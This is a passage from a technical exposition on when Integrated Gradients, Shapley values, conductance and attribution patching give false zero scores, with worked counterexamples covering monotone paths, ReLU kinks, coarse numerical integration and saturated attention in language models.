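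To restore the theorem, the paper adds an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. In the counterexample, the only monotone path is the segment on which $x_2=0$. The output is constant there, so the axiom forbids the score of −1.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) state the corrected result for models given by convergent power series. For these models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods. They extend the result to networks with ReLU units, as long as the scores are defined and the paths spend almost no time at points where the network is not differentiable.

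The new axiom forbids the method that produced the scores of 0 and 1 for $x_1(1-x_2)$, though it doesn't directly forbid the scores themselves, since neither is negative. A short argument shows why the method is forbidden, by proving the unchanged-feature rule without Friedman's theorem.

Let $f$ be any model and $j$ a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline. Let $f_0$ be $f$ with $x_j$ frozen at that value, and let $g = f - f_0$.

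- The frozen model $f_0$ doesn't depend on $x_j$, so the dummy axiom gives feature $j$ a score of zero for $f_0$.
- The remainder $g$ is zero wherever $x_j$ has its shared value, and so on every monotone path from baseline to input. Neither $g$ nor $-g$ ever falls there, so non-decreasing positivity forbids negative scores for both.
- By linearity, the scores for $-g$ are the scores for $g$ with their signs reversed. Since neither set may contain a negative number, all of them are zero.

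By linearity again, feature $j$'s score for $f$ is the sum of its scores for $f_0$ and $g$, which is zero. This and completeness together imply the null-attribution axiom.

For $f = x_1(1-x_2)$, the frozen model is $x_1$ and the remainder is $-x_1x_2$. The detour gives the frozen model the correct scores, 1 and 0. It gives the remainder −1 and 1 instead of two zeros, so the summed scores are 0 and 1. The remainder's false scores move the credit from feature 1 to feature 2.

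Some later accounts of Friedman's theorem repeat the uncorrected version. Janzing and colleagues, for example, state that any method satisfying the original axioms is an average of path methods, without requiring monotone paths. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* lists this broader claim, with a bound on path length, as a conjecture. Proving it would still not be enough for the null-attribution axiom, because the broader class includes the detour.

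### Which published paths keep unchanged features fixed

Any path that stays inside the box between baseline and input keeps the unchanged features fixed, even if it isn't monotone, because the box has no width in the direction of an unchanged feature.

The straight line of Integrated Gradients stays inside the box. So does the path in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a variant designed to reduce noise in the scores of images. This path moves only some of the features at a time, with priority given to those to which the output is currently least sensitive. At every point a feature either stays still or moves towards its input value, so an unchanged feature never moves. Because the path depends on the model, a weighted sum of two models may have a different path from either of them, and linearity can fail. The guarantee still holds, because the proofs of the null-attribution axiom above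 don't need linearity.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, regard confinement to the box as a drawback. Their path starts at the input and takes small steps that bring the network's internal representation closer to that of a reference example from another class. Its endpoint is the baseline. The path isn't confined to the box, so a feature could move away from its old value and return to it, receiving credit on the way. Zhuo and Ge prove that their method satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom, implementation invariance and symmetry, but they don't list Sensitivity(a).

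The IG² paper reports that, on ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 on a measure of agreement with the ground truth, compared with 0.599 for Guided Integrated Gradients and 0.536 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Part of that advantage may come from the baseline, since the other two methods used a black image. The null-attribution axiom would seldom apply to IG², because the analyst can't choose a baseline that differs from the input only in a given group. The lack of that guarantee is a serious limitation for an analyst who wants to compare two particular inputs.

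Zhuo and Ge also describe Blur IG, which runs between an image and a completely blurred copy of it. This path can leave the box too. For example, a mid-grey pixel might be beside a bright patch in an image whose average is the same mid-grey. As the blur increases, light from the patch first brightens the pixel, which later fades back to the average. The pixel has the same value at both ends of the path, but it may get a nonzero score because its value changes along the way.

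### Causal Integrated Gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients*, by Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, weakens the guarantee for a different reason. It uses points on the ordinary straight line but divides the credit at each point differently. The method is meant for data in which some features cause others. For example, a transcription factor, which is a protein that regulates genes, can raise the activity of a target gene. If the model uses only the target gene, Integrated Gradients may credit that gene alone, while the causal version gives some of the credit to the transcription factor.

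A feature's score therefore has two components. The direct component covers the feature's own change, except for any part that its causes explain. The indirect component covers the change that the feature is expected to cause in the features directly downstream, according to a causal graph and a model fitted to the data.

The paper's proof of Sensitivity(a) covers only the direct component. If only feature $i$ differs, its causes don't change and so account for none of its change. The direct component therefore equals the whole change in output, but the indirect component can cancel it.

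Suppose that $f = x_1 - x_2$ and that, in the causal model, $x_2$ normally rises by 1 whenever $x_1$ does. From the baseline $(0,0)$ to the input $(1,0)$, only $x_1$ changes, and the output rises from 0 to 1.

- The direct component for $x_1$ is 1, since its movement raises the output by 1.
- The indirect component for $x_1$ is −1, since a rise in $x_1$ should have raised $x_2$ by 1 and so lowered the output by 1.
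- The direct component for $x_2$ is 1. It stayed at 0 when the causal model expected it to reach 1, and this shortfall kept the output up.

The full scores are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. They add up to the output change, but $x_1$, the only feature that changed, gets zero credit. These scores are defensible as an answer to a causal question, because the output would normally have stayed the same and rose only because $x_2$ did not change with $x_1$. They would mislead a reader who wants to know which of the two model inputs changed.

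The problem does not arise if $S$ contains every feature directly downstream of its members. An unchanged feature outside $S$ then has only unchanged causes, so it has no movement or shortfall to be credited for. Its score is therefore zero, and $S$ gets the entire output change. In the example, the larger group $\{1,2\}$ gets $0+1=1$.

The indirect component also violates the dummy axiom, since a feature the model doesn't use can receive credit through its effect on one the model does use. The paper accepts this because the method is meant to find such upstream causes.

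### Averaging over several baselines

Both proofs assume a single baseline, but analysts often average scores over several, such as a black and a white image, or many training examples. One reason is that a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the model recognises a blackbird by its colour.

The average score can be zero even when the output differs from its value at every baseline. Suppose $f(x)=x$, the input is 0, and the baselines are −1 and 1. The output rises by 1 from the first baseline and falls by 1 from the second, so the scores are 1 and −1, and their average is 0.

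To see what the average measures, suppose that every baseline differs from the input only on $S$. With each baseline $x'$, the group gets exactly $f(x)-f(x')$. Averaging over the baselines gives

$$\phi(S) = f(x) - \text{the average of } f(x').$$

An averaged score of zero means that the output at the input equals the average output at the baselines. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* adapts Sensitivity(a) to require a non-zero score only if the output differs from that average. Averaged Integrated Gradients satisfies the adapted axiom. The axiom doesn't apply in the example because the output at the input and the average output at −1 and 1 are both 0.

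Janzing and colleagues defend zeros of this kind. Their example is the sum of two independent features, each either 1 or 2, for an input where both are 2. If the first feature is 2 with probability $p$, its score is $1-p$, so it gets less credit the more likely a 2 is. They argue that a feature exactly at its mean contributes nothing to the output's deviation from its average. That seems right if the question is why an output is unusual. An analyst who wants to know whether the group made a difference should look at the scores for each baseline before averaging them.

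### When the group is a direction

Researchers also apply attribution inside a network, to the vector of numbers (activations) that one layer passes to the next. Single coordinates of this vector often have no clear meaning, so the group of interest may be a direction, which is a fixed combination of many coordinates.

Apollo Research's post *Interpretability*, which explains why the organisation chose Integrated Gradients for this purpose, lists five axioms for such attributions. Four are familiar: implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which the post calls sensitivity. The fifth applies when we rotate the axes so that the activation vector, measured from its baseline, lies entirely along the first axis. The first component must then get the full attribution and the others must get zero.

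In effect, this extends the unchanged-feature rule to every direction. A component at right angles to the line from baseline to input has the same value at both points, so it must receive zero credit.

For a path method, the natural score of a direction with unit vector $u$ is

$$\phi_u = \int_0^1 \big(u\cdot\nabla f(\gamma(t))\big)\,\big(u\cdot\gamma'(t)\big)\,dt,$$

the output's response in that direction times the speed in that direction. On the straight line, the speed is zero in every direction at right angles to the line, so those directions get zero. A bent path has to move sideways at some point, even if it is monotone.

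Consider $f = (x_1^2 - x_2^2)/2$ on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and then to $(1,1)$. In the original coordinates nothing looks wrong. The features get 1/2 and −1/2, the same as from Integrated Gradients. Now rotate the axes, and let $s = (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ be the position along the diagonal and $r = (x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ the distance to its side. The model becomes $f = sr$. The sideways component $r$, which belongs to the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, is 0 at both ends. Its score is $\int s\,dr$, which comes to

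$$\int_0^1 \frac{x_1}{2}\,dx_1 - \int_0^1 \frac{1+x_2}{2}\,dx_2 = \frac14 - \frac34 = -\frac12.$$

The sideways direction, which hasn't changed, gets a credit of −1/2, and the diagonal direction gets 1/2. The output is 0 at both ends, so this example breaks only the coordinate axiom. The model $x_1 + x_2 - 2(x_1^2-x_2^2)$ also breaks the null-attribution axiom for directions. Its output rises by 2 between the same two points, but on the bent path the sideways direction gets a credit of 2 and the diagonal direction gets 0, even though only the diagonal direction changed.

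Apollo Research argues that the straight line is the only way to satisfy all five axioms. By Friedman's theorem, the method must be an average of monotone path methods, but the errors of different paths might cancel. In the example, the path through $(0,1)$ gives the sideways direction a score of +1/2, so the average over the two paths is zero. The proof therefore needs a model for which no monotone path can make the sideways score negative.

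The model $f = -\tfrac12 sr^2$ is simple enough to check by hand. Since $r$ is zero at both ends, integration by parts gives the sideways direction a score of

$$-\int s\,r\,dr = \tfrac12\int r^2\,ds.$$

On a monotone path, $s$ never decreases, so the score is positive if the path leaves the line and zero otherwise. An average of such scores can be zero only if almost all the paths are straight. The baseline Shapley value averages over paths along the edges of the box, so it fails the coordinate axiom.

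The argument works for averages of monotone path methods, but the post's other four axioms don't guarantee that a method belongs to this class, because the post omits non-decreasing positivity. Adding that axiom makes the argument sound.

The direction problem also affects conductance, a published method for neurons. Conductance moves the network's input along a straight line and credits each neuron for the resulting changes in its activation. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* notes that the activations may follow a path that isn't monotone.

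Suppose that a network has one input $x$ and two hidden neurons, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x(1-x)$, and that its output is $h_1 - 6h_1h_2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. The first neuron goes from 0 to 1, while the second rises to 1/4 and returns to 0. Their scores are

$$\int_0^1 \big(1-6t(1-t)\big)\,dt = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_0^1 (-6t)(1-2t)\,dt = 1.$$

All the credit goes to the neuron that is the same at both ends, and none to the one that differs. Apollo Research avoids this by drawing the straight line between the activations, from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, which gives the scores 1 and 0, but most points on this line are activations that no input to the network produces.

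Apollo Research still has no principled way to choose the baseline for hidden layers. If each layer's baseline is its average activation, for instance, feeding one layer's baseline forward generally doesn't produce the next layer's baseline, so the scores don't add up across layers.

The coordinate axiom also makes the answer trivial for a single example, since all the credit goes to the direction in which the activations differ from the baseline. Apollo Research therefore combines many examples by squaring the scores, averaging them and taking the square root, so that positive and negative scores can't cancel. The combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

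### A dispute over completeness

These proofs rely heavily on completeness, which not everyone accepts. A commenter on Apollo Research's post doubted that completeness is worth having, and said there is no sensible way to obtain it in neural networks or in other settings where people divide up credit, such as decision-making. The commenter also saw no reason to care about the model's slope at the baseline, which Integrated Gradients includes in its average.

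The author replied by asking whether the commenter also rejected Shapley values, since they too divide a total. The author argued that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised, and that unbounded scores can hardly be called attributions. The author was open to counterarguments and pointed out that the post's title calls the method only "decent".

The commenter has a point when several features differ and interact. For the product $x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, an analyst may reasonably report a removal effect of 1 for each feature, although these effects add up to 2. Requiring them to add up to 1 hides that each feature was necessary.

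The null-attribution axiom doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. When only the group differs, its removal effect equals the entire change in output. Someone who rejects completeness can therefore score groups by their removal effects and still satisfy the axiom.

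## Jumps, kinks, coarse steps and single gradients

The proof for path methods relies on a calculus step in which integrating the output's rate of change along the path gives the whole output change. This step fails for some models. Even where it holds, software samples the gradient at a limited number of points, sometimes only one, and can miss the change. A group may then get a computed score of zero even though it is the only difference between the input and the baseline.

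### Models that jump

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan if a risk rating $x$ is 0.5 or more, and an analyst explains the decision itself, coded as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The baseline rating is 0 and the input rating is 1, so the output rises by 1. But the slope is 0 at every rating except 0.5, where it is undefined, and a single point adds nothing to an integral. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the rating a score of 0.

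This is why Integrated Gradients doesn't work for decision trees. Their output is all flat stretches and jumps, so every feature would get zero. The baseline Shapley value gives the rating its full score of 1. If the model computes an estimated probability of default, an analyst who prefers gradients can explain that instead of the yes-or-no decision.

Ruling out jumps is not enough. The Cantor function rises from 0 to 1 without a jump, but almost all of it is flat. It equals 1/2 on the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, 1/4 and 3/4 on the middle thirds of the two remaining pieces, and so on forever. The flat stretches have a total length of $1/3 + 2/9 + 4/27 + \dots = 1$, so the slope is zero "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere except on a set of points with total length zero. Integrated Gradients again gives a score of 0 for an output change of 1.

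Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. In a footnote, they explain that the function must be continuous and its partial derivatives discontinuous only on a set of measure zero (one with no length, area or volume, depending on the number of features). The Cantor function meets both conditions, so their proposition is false as stated.

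Their condition has another gap when a model has several features, because a path has measure zero in the input space. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has partial derivatives everywhere except on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, which has no area, but the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along that diagonal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap by requiring the partial derivatives to exist almost everywhere along the path. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ between these two points, they treat the scores as undefined.

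This requirement ensures that the scores exist, but not that they add up to the output change. The Cantor function still meets it, with a well-defined score of 0. To guarantee completeness, the output must be absolutely continuous along the path. This means that we can make its total change over any collection of intervals as small as we like by making their total length small enough. The Cantor function fails this test. After 20 rounds of the construction, the pieces that are not yet flat have a total length of about 0.0003, yet the function's entire rise of 1 occurs within them.

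With one feature, absolute continuity is enough. With several, the model must also be differentiable at almost every point of the path, so that the chain rule correctly splits the output's rate of change among the features.

Ordinary neural networks are absolutely continuous. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* notes, in its proof for networks with kinks, that every layer is Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The whole network is then Lipschitz too, and its slope along any line integrates to the output change. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) assumes that the model is smooth along the path, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Since functions like the Cantor function don't arise as trained models, the practical concerns for an analyst are thresholds, rounding and trees.

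### Paths that run along a kink

A ReLU unit has a kink where its pre-activation (the input to the ReLU) is zero. The slope is 0 on one side and 1 on the other, so software has to choose a slope at the kink, usually 0. If the path only crosses the kink, this choice affects a single point and does no harm, but the path may also run along the kink for its whole length.

The group's total score is correct even when the path stays on a kink. Let $z(t)$ be the unit's pre-activation at time $t$ on the path. While the path stays on the kink, $z(t)$ stays at zero, so $z'(t)$ is also zero. The chain rule multiplies $z'(t)$ by the slope that the software chose, so the product is zero whatever the choice, which is correct because the unit's output doesn't change either. The same reasoning applies to each layer, so the software computes the output's rate of change correctly at almost every point. Only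 the group's features change along the path, so their scores add up to the change in output.

The split among the members has no such protection. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1) + x_2.$$

For any number $u$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) = u$. The first two terms therefore equal $x_1 - x_2$, and $f$ equals $x_1$ everywhere. When the input changes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the correct scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

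On the straight line between these points, both pre-activations are zero throughout. If the software uses the value $c$ for the slope of the ReLU at zero, it computes

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = c + c = 2c, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = -c - c + 1 = 1 - 2c.$$

With the usual choice $c=0$, $x_2$ gets a score of 1 although the model does not depend on it, and $x_1$, which determines the output, gets 0. The scores still add up to the output change of 1, so checking their sum does not reveal the error. If a programmer had written the same model as $f=x_1$, the software would have returned the correct scores.

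Setting $c=1/2$ gives the right answer in this example but not in general. Replacing the first term with $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2))$ leaves the function unchanged, because a second ReLU does nothing to a non-negative number. However, the software now multiplies two slopes of 1/2 for that term, and the scores become 3/4 and 1/4.

Another possible remedy is to replace the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation of it. This works in the original example, because $\mathrm{softplus}(u) - \mathrm{softplus}(-u)$ is also exactly $u$. But in the version with the double ReLU, the scores are 5/6 and 1/6 no matter how closely the softplus follows the ReLU. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that Integrated Gradients scores for ReLU networks agree with those for softplus approximations, but this agreement apparently requires a path that doesn't run along a kink.

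The analyst can also move the input slightly off the kink. With the input at $(1, 0.999)$, the first ReLU is active, the second is not, and the scores are the correct 1 and 0. This works because the kinks come from the way the model is written, while the function itself is smooth. If the function has a real kink, a small move only selects one of two very different answers. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* uses $f = |x_1-x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$ to show this:

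| Input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 1.001)$ | −1 | 1.001 | 0.001 |
| $(1,\ 0.999)$ | 1 | −0.999 | 0.001 |

The inputs differ by only 0.002, but the score of $x_1$ changes by 2. The pair's total is the same for both inputs and equals the output change.

Exact ties like these can arise in images. A max-pooling layer passes on the largest of several neighbouring values. If a patch has one uniform colour and the baseline is black, the neighbouring values are equal all along the path, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which pixel gets the credit. A zero for one pixel then means little, but the score of the whole patch is still reliable if nothing outside it differs from the baseline.

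### Too few steps

Software replaces the integral in Integrated Gradients with an average of the gradient at $m$ points on the line. This average can miss a steep rise completely. Let

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10000(x-0.505)}},$$

with baseline 0 and input 1. This is a smooth function, and its output rises by almost exactly 1. But nearly all of the rise happens between $x=0.504$ and $x=0.506$. With 50 points at 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1, the nearest one to the rise is 0.50, where the slope is only about $2\times10^{-18}$. The computed score is practically zero.

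Adding points doesn't improve the score steadily:

| Evenly spaced points | Computed score | Output change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 12.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 200 points, one falls exactly on 0.505, where the slope is 2,500. The average applies that slope to a whole step of length 0.005, which gives a score of 12.5.

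The simplest safeguard is to compare the sum of the scores with the output change, which takes only two more runs of the model. With 50 points, the sum is 0 and the change is 1, so the comparison reveals the error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* proves that for continuously differentiable models the difference between the sum and the change equals the error of the numerical integral.

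The theorem in that 2026 paper concerns the total. When only one group differs, the unchanged features get exactly zero, however few points the software uses, so the gap in the total is exactly the error in that group's score.

Repeating the calculation with twice as many points is a weaker test. In the example, 50 and 100 points give almost the same wrong answer. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth system, uses both tests. In one case, Integrated Gradients recovered 99.42% of the shift in a predicted temperature with only four steps. For other predictions, the gap at four steps varied considerably, so the paper suggests eight steps for users with a local graphics processor.

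The number of steps needed depends heavily on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues gave a range of 20 to 300 gradient calls. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the error changed little beyond about 500 steps, but Qwen converged more slowly and the paper used 1,000 steps for that model.

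Using a fixed number of steps can also waste computation when an analyst averages over many baselines. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five. The final calculation took 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every baseline had needed 2,048 points. *XU-RS* did not run the uniform calculation for comparison, so using fewer points may have reduced accuracy.

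Comparing totals can miss errors in the scores of individual group members, because those errors can cancel. For example, if $s$ is the steep function above and $f = s(x_1) - s(x_2) + x_1$, the exact scores for the change from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ are 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. With 50 points, the software misses both steep parts and returns 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 1, so comparing totals does not reveal that the zero for $x_2$ is false.

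Individual scores need a separate check of convergence. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the output change among the routes a signal can take through a network. On 1,012 images, the error in the total was already below 1% of the output change at the smallest number of steps tested. The paper also compared each route's contribution with its value at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the typical error was at least a hundred times smaller than the typical contribution. This is good evidence of convergence for that network, though the two calculations would also agree if both missed a steep rise.

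More steps cannot correct a method that gives some parts of the path more weight than others. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* shows that such weighted methods generally lose completeness. They can also violate the null-attribution axiom. For $f(x) = 2x - 1.5x^2$, the output rises from 0 to 0.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. If the method weights the slope at each point by $2\alpha$, so that points near the input count more, the score is

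$$\int_0^1 2\alpha\,(2-3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 0.$$

### One gradient in place of an experiment

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models want to know which components, such as single neurons, produce a given behaviour. They often use only one gradient because they have so many components to score. In activation patching, researchers test a component by first running the model on two prompts, such as one that names Barcelona and should continue with "Spain" and one that names Beijing and should continue with "China". They then repeat the first run with the component's activation replaced by its value from the second run, and measure how the probability of "Spain" changes.

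Write $a$ for the component's activation on the first prompt, $\delta$ for the difference between the two activations, and $M$ for the output as a function of this activation, with later layers recomputed. The true effect $\Delta$ and the estimate $\hat\Delta$ from attribution patching are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

In attribution patching, the original activation $a$ is the baseline and the replacement $a+\delta$ is the input. The activation's coordinates are the group, and the dot product sums their signed scores. Nothing else differs at the point of the swap, so under the null-attribution axiom this sum can't be zero when the true effect is nonzero. Attribution patching can violate the axiom for the same reason as the plain gradient with a saturated ReLU.

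Researchers accept this risk because the experiment needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. Attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers can then run the experiment on the components with the largest estimates. This exposes estimates that are too high, but it misses components with a false zero because they aren't selected for testing.

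### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two causes of false zeros and near-zeros. One is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. It compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from the others, and the softmax function turns the results into weights between 0 and 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends.

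Suppose a swap lowers the comparison score for one key from 10 to −10, and the output is the attention weight itself. The weight falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, so the true effect is about −1. The slope at the starting point is only 0.000045. Multiplying it by the change in score, −20, gives an estimate of −0.0009, less than a thousandth of the true effect.

Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly after each swap of a query or key, and to use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this recovers the whole effect. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes. In their tests on Pythia, a family of open language models, this change accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

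The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. But if the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −1.00, an error of about 11%, the estimated total is zero.

To avoid such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recompute the estimates, and average their absolute values, with a small correction for the blocked layer. In this example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 1.00, so the average cannot be zero. The method loses the sign of the effect and needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

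As evidence that cancellation caused the problem, they divided the direct effect by the total effect for the three neurons that this remedy helped most. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The two high ratios fit the explanation. The third neuron has no direct effect, so its problem must have another source, perhaps two indirect effects that cancel.

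Some false zeros may remain, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check that swaps random subsets of the remaining components and puts an upper limit on the effects that the estimates may have missed. They also find that blocking layers helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellations vary from prompt to prompt.

### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take a more general approach. They keep the next term of the Taylor expansion, which describes how the gradient itself changes in the direction of the swap:

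$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. It is too large to compute in full, but a second backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ directly. The correction includes the curvature of the whole network after the component. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based only on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse.

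The size of the correction relative to the original estimate, $|\delta^{\top}H\delta|/(2|\hat\Delta|)$, serves as a warning score. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

A correction calculated at a single point can still miss most of the effect. In the attention example, the warning score of 10 correctly indicates a problem, but the corrected estimate is only −0.010, against a true effect of −1. With a ReLU that is flat at $a$, both the gradient and the curvature are zero, so the correction leaves the false zero unchanged. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the swap into smaller steps and apply the correction at each one. Five steps bring the estimate in the attention example to −0.86.

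In their experiments, they measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the indirect-object task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In factual completion, it has to supply a fact. Some of the results for attention heads, the units that carry out attention, were:

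| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

The correction clearly helps on some tasks, but on Pythia-410M a single correction more than doubled the error in the indirect-object task, because the swaps are so large that the expansion overshoots. On factual completion, even five steps barely helped. Zhang and Wang write that one correction reduces the error on attention heads by 72–90%, but in their main table the reduction is more than 62% for only one of fourteen combinations of model and task.

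The table also includes Integrated Gradients, applied to each head separately with ten steps. Its error on factual completion with Pythia-410M was 63.91%. Exact integration would leave no error, since only the head's activation changes. Either ten steps are far too few for this task, or the integral and the experiment don't measure quite the same swap.

An underestimate can cause an investigation to miss an important component. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a list of the top 20 would omit it. The head's warning score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

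Correcting a component in this way takes two backward passes, while an exact swap takes one forward pass. The extra computation is a serious objection to the correction. For a component that the warning score has already flagged, it seems simpler to run the exact swap.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, build on such experiments. They noticed that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so they measure a small sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates for unmeasured components. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

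Adding the same amount to every unchecked estimate improves the average, but distinguishing a false zero from a true one requires information about each component. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task, so measurements on earlier prompts can show which components to test on later ones. They also used the recurring errors to correct each component's average effect, which reduced the error of these averages by 75–79% on factual completion. Earlier measurements can therefore reveal a component that attribution patching regularly scores near zero by mistake, provided that they included that component.

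## When features outside the group change too

Analysts usually compare an input with a baseline such as a black image or an empty text, so almost every feature changes. The null-attribution axiom constrains a group's score only if the group includes every changed feature. A phrase or an image region may therefore get a score of zero even though the output changes a great deal. Some of these scores are correct, but others are given to groups that have a large effect on the output.

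When features outside the group change too, the group's insertion and removal effects help distinguish its contribution from theirs. The two effects can differ because insertion is measured with the other features at their baseline values, and removal with them at their input values.

Sarpong and Commey describe similar tests for the features with the largest scores. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the output when those features are removed, and "sufficiency" is the drop when only those features are kept.

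Unless stated otherwise, the examples below go from a baseline of all zeros to an input of all ones.

### Features that offset each other

When $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each change from 0 to 1, the output of $f = x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ also rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value both give the features scores of 1, −1 and 1, so the group $\{1,2\}$ gets 0.

This zero is harmless because the pair as a whole made no difference to the output. Returning the pair to its baseline values leaves the output at $f(0,0,1) = 1$, and inserting the pair alone into the baseline leaves it at $f(1,1,0) = 0$.

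The group's members did affect the output individually. Returning only $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and returning only $x_2$ raises it to 2. If $x_1$ were a missed payment and $x_2$ a long record with the bank, an applicant would want to know that one offset the other. It therefore helps to show the members' scores next to the group's.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, confirm that real inputs contain evidence against the model's answer. The output rose when they blanked out this evidence in images of handwritten digits. But on Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign of a feature's effect poorly. A group score near zero on such a model may come from feature scores with unreliable signs that happen to cancel.

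### Features that need or duplicate each other

A single feature can also have no effect when inserted but a large effect when removed. For example, the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ is 1 only if both features are 1. Inserting $x_1$ alone has no effect, because $f(1,0) = 0$, but removing it when both features are present lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ acts as a logical OR, since one feature is enough for an output of 1. Here the results are reversed. Inserting $x_1$ alone raises the output to 1, but removing it while $x_2$ is present changes nothing. Similarly, if a film review calls the film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", either word may be enough for a negative label.

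Integrated Gradients and the baseline Shapley value give each feature 1/2 in both models. The AND calculation appeared earlier. For OR, the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$. On the straight line this equals $1-\alpha$, which integrates to 1/2. In the Shapley calculation, the feature switched first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1/2.

Both methods thus avoid a zero, but they give the same scores for AND and OR, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether the model needed both features or either one was enough. The reader can find out by running the two experiments.

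The two methods agree here, as they do on any multilinear function, meaning a weighted sum of products of distinct features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that these are exactly the functions for which only one path attribution method meets two conditions: the scores don't depend on the features' units or zero points, and relabelling the features only relabels the scores.

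For other models, Integrated Gradients can give zero credit to a feature that the output depends on. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, it gives $x_2$ zero credit even though returning $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

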